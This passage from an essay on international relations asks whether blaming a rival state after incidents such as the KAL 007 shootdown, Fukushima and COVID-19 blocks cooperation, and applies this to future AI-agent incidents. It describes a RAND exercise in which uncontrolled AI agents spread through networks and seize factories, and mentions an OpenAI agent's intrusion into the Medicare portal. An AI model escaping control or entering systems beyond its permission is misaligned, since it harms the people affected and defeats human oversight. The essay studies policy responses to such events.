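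Flight 007 is a harder test because a state had killed civilians. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean Air Lines plane after it strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials first concealed the shootdown, then said the plane had been on a spying mission. President Reagan called the shootdown a massacre and closed the American offices of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline. Several allies suspended flights to and from the Soviet Union. In March 1984, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, condemned the attack.

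Two months later, ICAO's members unanimously amended the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, and the Soviet delegation joined in the applause, according to The Press' *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984). The amendment, Article 3 bis, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It also contains two provisions useful to Moscow. A state may order an intruding plane to land, and every state must keep its civil aircraft from being used for improper purposes, which the Soviet government could read as covering the spying it had alleged.

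The way the negotiators worked probably helped. The amendment grew out of a proposal by France and Austria, according to a French Senate report, so it didn't come from the accusers. The Press reported that delegates hardly discussed flight 007 during three weeks of debate. ICAO's council had already condemned the Soviet Union, so the assembly could work on a rule to protect future airliners without asking Moscow to admit fault. The rule also applied to the accusers, including the United States, whose warship shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people.

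Article 3 bis took much longer to enter into force than the Chernobyl notification convention, which took a month. It became binding only on 1 October 1998, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. A defender of the argument could attribute the delay to blame, but part of the gap arose because the amendment needed 102 ratifications, while the notification convention needed only three countries to accept it.

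Other cooperation came sooner. In July 1984 the superpowers concluded the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), which added fax machines to the hotline so that leaders could send each other maps and charts. A year later the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan agreed to connect their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The US government agreed to this cooperation in aviation while it was still sanctioning the Soviet airline Aeroflot.

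Moscow, however, hid the flight recorders for nine years after Soviet divers recovered them in 1983. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, a review of the Soviet archives by Martynov (1992), was still marked "Top Secret" in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Russia joined a consensus to complete the investigation only at the end of that year, according to the minutes of an ICAO council meeting (*C-MIN 137/15*). Even then, the Russian representative stressed that the states concerned would take full part in all aspects of the investigation. ICAO concluded in 1993 that Soviet air defence had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not done everything it could to identify it. That suggests recklessness more than a decision to kill airline passengers. For ten years, then, states had been able to agree on new rules despite the blame,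 but not on a joint account of the facts.

### CrowdStrike and Fukushima

If the argument is right, incidents without an adversary should help cooperation. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. According to the company, its software tried to read a twenty-first input when it had received only twenty, and so tried to access memory it shouldn't have. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

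Hardly anyone suspected a foreign government once CrowdStrike had explained the outage, and no treaty followed. A US House committee questioned an executive, who apologised, and Delta Air Lines sued. The company could make the fixes itself, such as testing updates properly and sending them to a few customers first, so governments had little to negotiate about. The danger was also less widely shared than it seemed, because few Chinese organisations used CrowdStrike and China was largely unharmed. The United States' main rival therefore had little reason to fear a similar outage, at least from this product.

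Fukushima is a harder case for the argument because it resembles Chernobyl in many ways. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to a Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan was on good terms with most of the countries that build reactors, and the IAEA already had the relevant treaties. IAEA members adopted a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and owners of existing plants to upgrade them towards that standard. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in February 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force.

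Fukushima led to one binding result, Japan's decision to ratify a 1997 treaty on compensation for nuclear damage, which brought the treaty into force in April 2015. Chernobyl still produced more binding law, even though the 1986 accident happened in a hostile state that had concealed it. The most likely explanation is that by 2011, governments had already accepted the duties that cost little, such as warning their neighbours. The remaining duties were expensive, and Washington and Moscow were on the same side about them.

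### COVID-19, where nobody could settle the cause

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019. The virus may have passed from animals to people, perhaps at a market, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in the city that studied bat viruses. The country and the damage are the same in both accounts, and neither involves an attack. They differ mainly in who was at fault. Even if the origin was natural, people could still blame China for the wildlife trade or for the government's secrecy in the first weeks.

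Governments used the uncertainty about COVID-19's origin from the start. In the spring of 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while President Trump promoted the laboratory account. Australia called for an independent inquiry, and China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley. In March 2021, scientists from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely. But WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accused China of withholding data from that inquiry, according to McGregor (2021), *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*. In May, President Biden's health secretary, Xavier Becerra, asked for a "transparent, science-based" follow-up, according to KFF Health News' *Pressure Rises For ‘Transparent’ Investigation Into Covid’s Origins*. China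 did not let a second mission into the country.

In June 2025 an expert group convened by WHO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals. China had still not given it hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about laboratory safety. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, Tedros said that WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin but had received neither the reports nor the underlying data, so every hypothesis had to remain under consideration.

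By then the US government had taken a position, and the White House's page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents the laboratory account as true. On 20 May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told WHO's annual assembly by video that the organisation had worked with China to "promote the fiction" of an animal origin, according to the transcript at American Rhetoric. China's delegate replied that the United States should "cease smearing" (Fletcher, *US Health Secretary Robert F Kennedy Jr Extends Olive Branch to WHO*, 2025). The accusations later extended to American officials. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said showed the infectious disease official Anthony Fauci influencing intelligence assessments of the origin (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026).

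On the day of Kennedy's speech, the same assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, after more than three years of talks. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstaining, according to IISD (2025). It covers prevention, technology sharing, emergency health workers, and supply chains for vaccines and medicines. According to Think Global Health, it is the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards making medical products in more places. Its article on prevention addresses both infections from animals and laboratory safety, so a government could support it without deciding where COVID-19 came from.

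The pandemic agreement is cautious. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, and investigators no right to enter a country after an outbreak. It is also not in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. They now aim for May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports. The main cause of the delay is a disagreement over access to vaccines, which has little to do with Wuhan. Poorer countries want guaranteed access in return for their samples, and richer countries with large drug companies are reluctant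 to promise too much.

China, the accused country, stayed in WHO and pledged it another $100 million a year for five years, while the United States, the main accuser, left. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy to World Health Assembly* (2025), a US government release, cites China's influence as one reason for leaving, along with bureaucracy and conflicts of interest. The administration also objected to the agreement as a threat to American sovereignty. Slovakia, which abstained, had forced the vote because its prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, according to Reuters (2025). The other abstainers, who included Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, had reasons ranging from sovereignty to the lack of consensus.

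The Biden administration pressed China about the virus's origin and still helped negotiate the agreement, while the Trump administration accused China more bluntly and refused to take part. Different beliefs about the virus may explain some of this difference, but the two administrations also disagreed about international organisations in general. Other countries adopted the agreement without the United States. Kavanagh, a health policy expert quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, even thought the US absence from the final negotiations might have had some benefit.

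Blame may have done more damage to the investigation than to the agreement. Even without being accused, China had reason to withhold its data, since the data might have been embarrassing. But American politicians were demanding compensation and Missouri was suing China in a US court, so Chinese officials could expect anything they released to be used against them.

### Do relations decide who gets blamed?

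A sceptic can accept all of this and still suspect that bad relations cause both the blame and the lack of agreement.

An invented example shows how misleading the raw pattern could be. Of 40 incidents, 20 are between hostile states and 20 are between friendly ones. The victims blame the other state in 16 of the hostile cases and 4 of the friendly ones. In this example, blame has no effect, and an agreement follows a quarter of the hostile cases and three quarters of the friendly ones.

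| | Blamed | Not blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pairs | 4 agreements in 16 incidents | 1 in 4 |
| Friendly pairs | 3 in 4 | 12 in 16 |
| All pairs | 7 in 20 (35%) | 13 in 20 (65%) |

Agreements appear almost twice as likely without blame, although blame did nothing.

Some evidence supports the sceptic's view. The media scholar Robert Entman compared American news coverage of the Soviet downing of flight 007 with coverage of the US Navy's downing of an Iranian airliner five years later. In both cases a military had killed hundreds of airline passengers, apparently after misidentifying the plane. American media largely presented the Soviet action as a moral outrage and the American one as a technical failure. Another example is China's response when Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant in August 2023. China banned Japanese seafood, although the IAEA had found the release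 consistent with international safety standards. China eased the ban in June 2025, but reportedly halted imports again that November, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan, and again cited the water. The timing suggests that the renewed halt had more to do with the dispute than with any change in the water.

Jervis argued that a spiral of hostility may reflect an underlying conflict rather than cause it, according to a summary of his work at adambrown.info. In *Psychology and Security*, he also doubted that a more conciliatory American policy would have brought more than a temporary détente, since Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence. If two governments' aims conflict, correcting misperceptions about who caused an incident will do little to help them cooperate.

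One reply is to compare incidents involving the same rival. Between 1978 and 1986, Western governments dealt with the Soviet Union over the crash of a nuclear-powered satellite (Cosmos 954, for which Canada sought and received compensation), the destruction of Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the Chernobyl reactor fire. They punished Moscow only for the airliner, the one case in which a Soviet officer had ordered someone to fire. Relations were poor throughout, though they improved a little before Chernobyl, and it is hard to believe that Reagan would have closed Aeroflot's offices if flight 007 had crashed because of a Soviet radar fault.

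The timing of China's tariffs on Australian barley gives weaker support. China imposed them within weeks of Australia's call for an inquiry, which suggests that the implied accusation mattered. But the two countries had been quarrelling since at least 2018, and China had opened its trade case on barley that year. Survey experiments offer a cleaner test because researchers can change only the culprit in the story.

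If relations decided everything, the sceptic also can't easily explain why Washington and Moscow reached agreements so soon after the missile crisis, and again in 1984. Reverse causation probably explains much of the raw contrast between blamed and unblamed incidents, and quite possibly most of it. But it doesn't explain why governments respond so differently to a deliberate act and a mistake by the same rival.

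### Which premises survive

The premise about intent and identity holds up best. Intent seems to affect how a government responds, even within one rivalry, while the identity of the suspected state affects how quickly the government concludes that the act was intentional. Identity should therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about an AI agent often will be in the first days after an incident.

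The premise that cooperating with a rival after blaming it looks weak holds only for visible, one-sided concessions. Leaders who have blamed a rival can still accept duties that bind both sides equally, and they can make other concessions in secret. Accepting a rule that applies to everyone and was proposed by a third country avoids most of the problem.

Premise 3 is wrong about cooperation in general, since governments have punished a rival and negotiated with it in the same year, even in the same industry. But it looks right about shared investigations, because the accused state controls much of the evidence and each threat of punishment gives it another reason to withhold that evidence. This would matter a lot after an AI incident, because the accusing state may be unable to prevent another one without the accused state's logs.

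The premise that accidents lead to agreement needs the most revision. They do so only if both sides face the same risk, neither can deal with it alone, and both can accept the remedy. The CrowdStrike outage did not meet the first two conditions, and the Swiss proposal after Fukushima did not meet the third. The Cuban missile crisis met all three, even though it began with a deliberate act.

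## What crisis exercises and survey experiments show

Exercises and surveys let researchers keep the harm the same and change only the suspect. In an exercise, researchers bring together experienced people and record how they reason, usually without a comparison group. In a survey experiment, they give large groups different versions of the same story and compare the answers, but the respondents have nothing at stake. Neither method can show what a government would do in a real crisis, though both can give some idea of whether blame changes what people want it to do.

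### A cyberattack with several suspects

In spring 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, began running an exercise about a cyberattack that nobody could explain. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs with 50 participants in all. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

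Participants first learned that someone had hacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, other countries had suffered similar attacks, and the government could not tell who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

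Every group spent part of the first half discussing who the most likely culprit was, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
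| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Participants thought the United States had to choose between mobilising against China and asking for its close cooperation. Yet the United States punished the Soviet Union over flight 007 and still agreed on an aviation treaty with it eight months later. Speed and the use of military force probably explain the difference. In the exercise, both responses had to happen within days, and Chinese leaders who saw American forces heading for the Taiwan Strait would be unlikely to open their networks to American engineers.

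The groups also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. By containing the damage, such measures could let a government wait longer before deciding whom to blame. But waiting also had risks. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

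By the second half, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted a back channel for discussing rogue agents to be set up before any crisis. In September 2026, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The groups also asked for a quick way to find an agent's origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

The exercise is good evidence that people with relevant experience think attribution matters, but weaker evidence of how much it would change their decisions. Smith and colleagues did not give some groups a Chinese culprit and others a terrorist one. Participants said what they would do if China were responsible, but they might act differently in a real crisis. The groups also differed a lot. Eleven of the twelve people in the third group were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, while all eleven in the fourth were current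 or former government officials. The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs and identified the main issues from notes on the discussions.

Participants learned that the agents were out of control, but apparently not who had built them. The scenario did not include the harder case in which a Chinese company had built them. Participants might then have wanted to punish China just when they needed its help.

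A later RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), begins with the accidental release of a virus that an AI system helped to create. The virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants. Their recommendations depended on how much they thought AI changed the biological threat, whether they preferred restricting AI models or focusing on dangerous actors, where they saw the thresholds for escalation, and how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better outbreak surveillance.

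This roughly fits the idea that accidents turn people's attention from punishment to prevention. But a pandemic requires surveillance and treatment whoever started it, so the type of harm may explain the priority given to them just as well as the lack of an attacker does. Rivals were also a large part of the problem, even though the release was accidental, because they were trying to obtain the same weapons.

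### How certain, and of whom

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) provides the kind of comparison that the exercises lack. The researchers showed 2,025 Americans pairs of imaginary cyberattacks on the United States. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom.

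Support for retaliating against a cyberattack fell as people became less certain who was responsible. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* reports an estimate that a government needs to be about 60% certain before the public will support a response, though the threshold depends on the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain.

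A simple model helps to interpret the threshold. Suppose that punishing the right country does good *b*, punishing the wrong one does harm *c*, and the suspect is guilty with probability *p*. Retaliation is worthwhile if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so the threshold is *c*/(*b* + *c*). A threshold of 60% means that punishing an innocent country does 1.5 times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good. If the ratio were four for allies, their threshold would be 80%. Respondents presumably didn't calculate this, but the model shows how a reasonable person could require more certainty about Britain than about China.

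A less reasonable explanation is that some respondents may have counted a country's history of attacks twice, treating a 50% chance that China was guilty as if it were 70%. The intelligence agencies' estimate, which respondents already had, should take that history into account. More evidence could correct this mistake, but it would do less to change the minds of people who understand the odds and care less about wronging China.

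The suspect's identity mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. So the same technical finding about a Chinese AI company could lead to different public demands depending on which party's voters a president needs to satisfy. Rivalry alone may not explain the gap in responses to the two suspects, since China and Britain also differ in military power and political system.

### When the attacker is unknown

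In the first days after an incident, investigators may have no suspect. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, studied how this affects people's judgement. They showed 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel seven short descriptions of attacks each and asked whether each attack was cyberterrorism. The descriptions combined attackers, methods, motives, outcomes and targets at random.

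Respondents were 8.7 percentage points less likely to use that label if the attacker was unknown than if it was a foreign country (95% confidence interval about 6.5 to 10.9 points). The difference between a major explosion and no damage was smaller, at 5.4 points. An unknown motive reduced use of the label by 3.1 points compared with revenge. But respondents were still willing to use it for hackers who only had ties to a foreign government. Many AI companies have such ties through contracts or investors, so a newspaper could easily describe one of their agents in similar terms.

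These results are about whether respondents called an event terrorism, and a person who declines to use that label may still want retaliation. Every event described was also an attack, so respondents had no chance to conclude that it was an accident.

Some people suspect a state is behind an attack even when none is named. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was either the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Of the 245 cadets who read the version with no named sponsor, 58% guessed that a state was behind the group. Forty-four named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. The attackers had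 crossed the border into Somalia, which was a reason to suspect foreign support, but nothing in the description pointed to China.

In a real case described by Georgia Tech, reports of a major cyberattack on a Florida water plant caused alarm, but the cause turned out to be an employee's mistake. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* offers an explanation for such errors. Just after an incident, people lack the information to identify a culprit, so they rely on a narrow range of explanations from elites and blame familiar enemies.

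Leaving the culprit unnamed probably calms the public on average, but many people will still blame a familiar rival. Among cadets who were given no named sponsor, 38% chose Iran, China or Russia. The general public might guess differently, since cadets study this kind of conflict and tend to be more hawkish than civilians.

### Deaths, anger and delay

The harm itself matters too, although researchers disagree about how much. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel realistic mock television news reports about an attack on a railway. In some versions a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In others the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attack was either conventional or a cyberattack by someone investigators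 had not yet identified. A control group watched no report. The 1,848 respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

Support for strikes was just as high after a deadly cyberattack as after a deadly conventional attack. It was about 0.4 points lower after a cyberattack that only cost money. That difference is about as large as the effect of moving one or two steps to the right on a seven-point political scale, where each step raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

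Shandler and colleagues found that anger explained much of the effect, and that anxiety and a sense of threat did not explain it in the same way. This finding is less secure than the others because they randomly assigned the news reports but could not randomly assign anger. They also cite earlier research showing that angry people may support action against groups that merely resemble the culprit. Anger about an untraced AI agent could turn into anger at a rival state in this way.

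Two details make the railway study harder to apply. The differences between the versions came mainly from Britain and Israel, while Americans' support for strikes varied little. The control group, which had seen no report, was as hawkish as the people who had watched the derailment. A follow-up survey of 737 people suggested that the control group had imagined an attack with many deaths. If that is right, a government that announces "a serious AI incident" without giving details may provoke more anger than one that promptly explains that nobody died.

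Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion about damage. They varied the type of attack, the harm it did, the timing and the certainty of the attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. Support depended most on how covert the attack was, and was lower if victims discovered the attack late or could not be sure who was responsible. This was true of both physical attacks and cyberattacks. The results may differ from those of the railway study partly because the researchers chose different kinds of harm, since deaths and stolen money differ in more than scale.

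The finding about timing is relevant to AI incidents because victims may discover them late. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal nearly three months after it happened. Such a delay may make people less eager to punish the original act, but it can also create a new grievance, as Soviet silence did after Chernobyl.

In their West Point study, Sukin and Hedgecock examined attacks that a state can deny. Half the scenarios described a cyberattack and half an armed attack, and cadets chose an armed, cyber or non-military response, or none. The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack than after an open one, but the responses they chose were milder overall. The researchers argue that a deniable attack is a low-level one, so people can escalate a little without much risk. After an open attack by a foreign army, the next step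 up may be war, so people become more cautious.

The definition of escalation may explain part of this result. It included answering a cyberattack with an armed attack, and answering an insurgent group's attack by striking the state that sponsored it. Neither is possible after an armed attack by the Iranian army, so there were fewer ways to escalate. This problem doesn't affect the finding about milder responses. A state can nearly always deny involvement when an AI agent run by one of its companies causes harm, so the cadets' answers suggest that it would face some retaliation, though probably limited.

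### Accidents and apologies

The experiments discussed so far involved intentional harm. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) surveyed American national security experts, rather than the public, about a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon used AI than if only humans had operated it.

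Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg favour the interpretation that experts forgive machines less readily than people. But the experts may instead have blamed the rival for deploying a weapon it could not fully control. If so, the result may not apply to a commercial agent that the rival's government neither built nor deployed. The comparison was also between two kinds of accident, so it shows that "accident" is a weaker excuse when AI is involved, but not how much better an AI accident looks than a deliberate attack.

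Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that the experts were less likely to take military action if AI, rather than humans, had analysed the intelligence. Investigators of AI incidents may have to use AI because there can be too much data for people to review. OpenAI, for example, had to review billions of agent runs to explain the Medicare breach. If leaders trust such analysis less, they may hesitate to act on it, which would help when it wrongly blames a rival but do harm when it correctly clears one.

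A government can also apologise for what its company did. *The impact of political apologies on public opinion* describes large survey experiments in Japan and the United States about grievances from the Second World War. An apology raised approval of the apologising government in the country that received it, but risked a backlash at home, particularly among people who favour a hierarchy between groups. Mattes and Weeks (2025) argue that an apology can improve a state's image abroad by reassuring others about its future behaviour, although it could also make the state look weak. They examined this with American survey experiments about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the history of Germany's 1951 apology for the Holocaust.

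Those apologies concern deliberate wrongs. Apologising for an accident should be easier at home, because it admits much less. But people abroad may find the apology harder to believe, because it includes the claim that there was an accident. If country B's government apologises because an agent strayed into A's hospitals, people in A who suspect an attack will probably regard the apology as part of the cover story. Handing over the agent's logs with the apology would give them something to check.

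People also have views about foreign technology before anything goes wrong. In a British survey experiment, Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found that people choosing which technologies to buy favour those from friendly countries. Someone who already distrusts a Chinese product may need less evidence to believe that a fault in it was deliberate, although preferring an American product is very different from blaming the Chinese government for a fault.

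### Testing a foreign company's accident

None of these experiments tests what happens when a foreign company's AI system causes harm by accident. Researchers could test this with fairly standard methods. Each respondent would read a news report about a company's AI agent that disables the admissions systems of nine hospitals for three days. The damage would be the same in every version of the report, but the company would be either British or Chinese, and investigators would have concluded either that the agent misread its instructions or that the company's government ordered the attack.

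With invented numbers, the share of American respondents who support sanctions might look like this:

| | Accident | Ordered attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British company | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Chinese company | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

In this example, intent matters for both countries, and respondents are harsher towards China in both columns. The most informative figure is the 15-point gap between the two differences, which means that a finding of accident protects China less than it protects Britain. If the gap were zero, people might dislike China more but would make the same allowance for accidents by either country.

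Measuring such a gap takes many respondents because it is a difference between two differences. Researchers would need about 350 people per version, or 1,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. For an 8-point gap, they would need about 4,900 in all, more than twice as many as Jardine and colleagues surveyed.

The survey should also ask respondents how likely they think it is that the harm was deliberate. Many may not believe the investigators when the company is Chinese, and this question would separate disbelief from a wish to punish China even for an accident. Another version could state that the cause is still unknown, as it is at the start of most incidents. A third could describe a company that skipped its safety tests, because real accidents often involve negligence.

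The experiments on cyberattacks focused on retaliation. To learn whether blame prevents cooperation, researchers would have to ask about both retaliation and cooperation, since someone might want sanctions against China and also a joint investigation or a treaty on AI agents. They could then tell respondents that the foreign government had denied everything, apologised, or apologised and handed over the logs, and ask the same questions again.

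Varying who makes the accusation would also be useful. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, used two survey experiments to explore how Americans judge claims about who is behind a cyberattack, assuming that politics might complicate those judgements. For an AI incident, the accuser could be the president, an opposition politician, a security company or a panel of foreign experts. Repeating the study in China with an American company would show whether Chinese respondents have the same suspicion of that company.

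Even a very good survey would measure opinions a few minutes after people read about an imaginary event. Real events are covered in the news for weeks, and politicians argue about them. Surveying the same people again a month later, with new evidence in between, would come somewhat closer to those conditions.

### How far public opinion binds governments

Public attitudes affect policy only if governments pay attention to them. Hedgecock and Sukin cite research suggesting that public support for a conflict may encourage a government to join it and that opposition can hold a government back, although scholars once thought the public's views on foreign policy were too incoherent to have much influence. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer consider the public's influence on traditional foreign policy real but limited. They expect the public to have more influence on policy about cyber threats,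 because experts and politicians have not agreed on how to classify these threats. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have cited their constituents' views on cyberterrorism in speeches.

AI incidents seem likely to resemble cyber threats in this respect, since governments have few settled rules for responding to them. Singer also expects public attitudes to matter more for new technologies than for earlier ones, partly because ordinary people buy and use them. Millions of voters, for example, will have opinions about AI agents because they have one on their phone.

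However, public pressure to act may leave governments a good deal of freedom in how they respond. The United States and its allies took more than seven months to accuse Russia over NotPetya, so they do not seem to have been reacting to irresistible public pressure. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Abramson and Baram on cyber intrusions in the Gulf, where states used face-saving ways to avoid escalation even when they were confident about who had attacked them. They also cite Shandler's argument that leaders can answer demands for retaliation with a cyber operation, because the public can't easily judge its severity.

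The RAND exercise also gives some reason to doubt that officials would feel bound by the public. Only two of the four groups chose to discuss the public's response. They worried mainly about panic in the first half and, in the second, about what people might do to protect themselves, such as destroying robots that could be dangerous. Some participants wanted to encourage this, while others feared it would destroy equipment the government needed. Smith and colleagues do not list public demands for revenge among the main issues. That may partly reflect the setting, since people playing advisers for two hours do not have to face voters or journalists afterwards.

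Public opinion probably constrains leaders most after they have publicly accused a rival. Before that, many people are unsure whom to blame and will listen to officials. Afterwards, a leader who learns that the incident was an accident has to persuade the same people to reconsider their view of the rival. A leader who immediately blames China may therefore create public pressure that makes it hard to work with China later.

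## How an incident comes to be treated as a national security threat

Publicly accusing a rival can limit a leader's later choices, but it can also let the leader do things that voters, courts and legislators would not normally allow. In an example from *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, smoke from a new coal plant in country B kills ten people a year across the border in country A. Hardly anyone would expect A to bomb the plant, but if B fired a missile that killed five people in A, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

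Some international relations scholars use the concept of securitization to explain why only some incidents are treated as national security threats, a difference that the number of deaths can't explain. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

### How a claim about security works

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compared declaring a security problem to making a bet or a promise, because saying the words is itself the act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver thought that mainly elites could make this claim, and that they could easily abuse it.

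In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) turned the idea into a framework. A speaker tells an audience that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. The attempt succeeds if the audience will "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed".

*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes the 1998 book's list of three conditions that make a security claim more likely to succeed. The claim has to follow the usual form, describing a threat to survival that requires immediate action. The speaker needs authority with the audience. The threat needs features that make the claim easier to believe, such as a history of attacks by the same country.

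Attempts can also fail. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had long justified repression by calling dissent a threat to the state, but in 1989 nobody in their ruling circles was willing to make that claim again. Wæver adds that an attempt is risky because the speaker raises the stakes. If A's president called the failure of the hospital computers an attack on the nation and nobody believed it, people would take the next warning less seriously.

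Wæver's discussion of the environment is most relevant to accidents. Environmental threats are generally unintentional, which makes them no less serious but puts them outside what Wæver calls the "realm of will". Traditionally, security was about one state trying to impose its will on another. An accident fits this idea of a security threat badly, and blaming a rival makes it fit better because there is then an opponent who has intentions. But an opponent isn't strictly necessary. In 2020, governments confined people to their homes because of a virus, and most of the public accepted it.

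Most dangers are never treated as national security threats. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish threats, risks and ordinary political issues. A threat calls for defence and can justify secrecy. A risk calls for precautions, such as safety margins, and an ordinary issue calls for trade-offs with other goods. A government that secretly orders a foreign company's servers disabled is treating the company's AI agent as a threat, while one that requires agents to get permission before entering a new network is treating them as a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the risk approach a kind of securitization too. That seems too broad, since nobody has to tolerate a broken rule when a safety rule is made in the normal way.

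### Estonia and the missing culprit

In April 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Members of the Russian minority protested, and attackers then flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the country's two largest banks with traffic until the sites stopped working. Estonia's foreign minister accused Russia, and its defence minister spoke of a national security situation.

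In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) judge that these claims only partly succeeded. Estonian officials said they had traced some early traffic to addresses in the Russian president's administration, but Russia replied that hackers could have misused those addresses. Later attacks came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries. NATO and the EU avoided endorsing the accusation. NATO did not invoke Article 5, its collective defence clause, but it sent experts, adopted a cyber defence policy and supported a new research centre in Tallinn.

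Estonia thus received the kinds of help that could be given without knowing who was responsible. Hansen and Nissenbaum think the lack of a proven link to the Russian state weakened its case for more help. The limited damage also weakened that case, since power and transport kept working and nobody died from the cyberattack. We therefore can't tell from Estonia's experience how much blame matters by itself.

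Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe three patterns that are unusually prominent in claims about cyber security. One, which they call hypersecuritization, is a story in which one failure sets off many others until the banks, the economy and the army all stop working. No such chain of disasters had happened when they wrote, so sceptics could call the story exaggerated but couldn't prove it impossible. RAND's exercise about hacked cars, robots and power systems had a similar plot.

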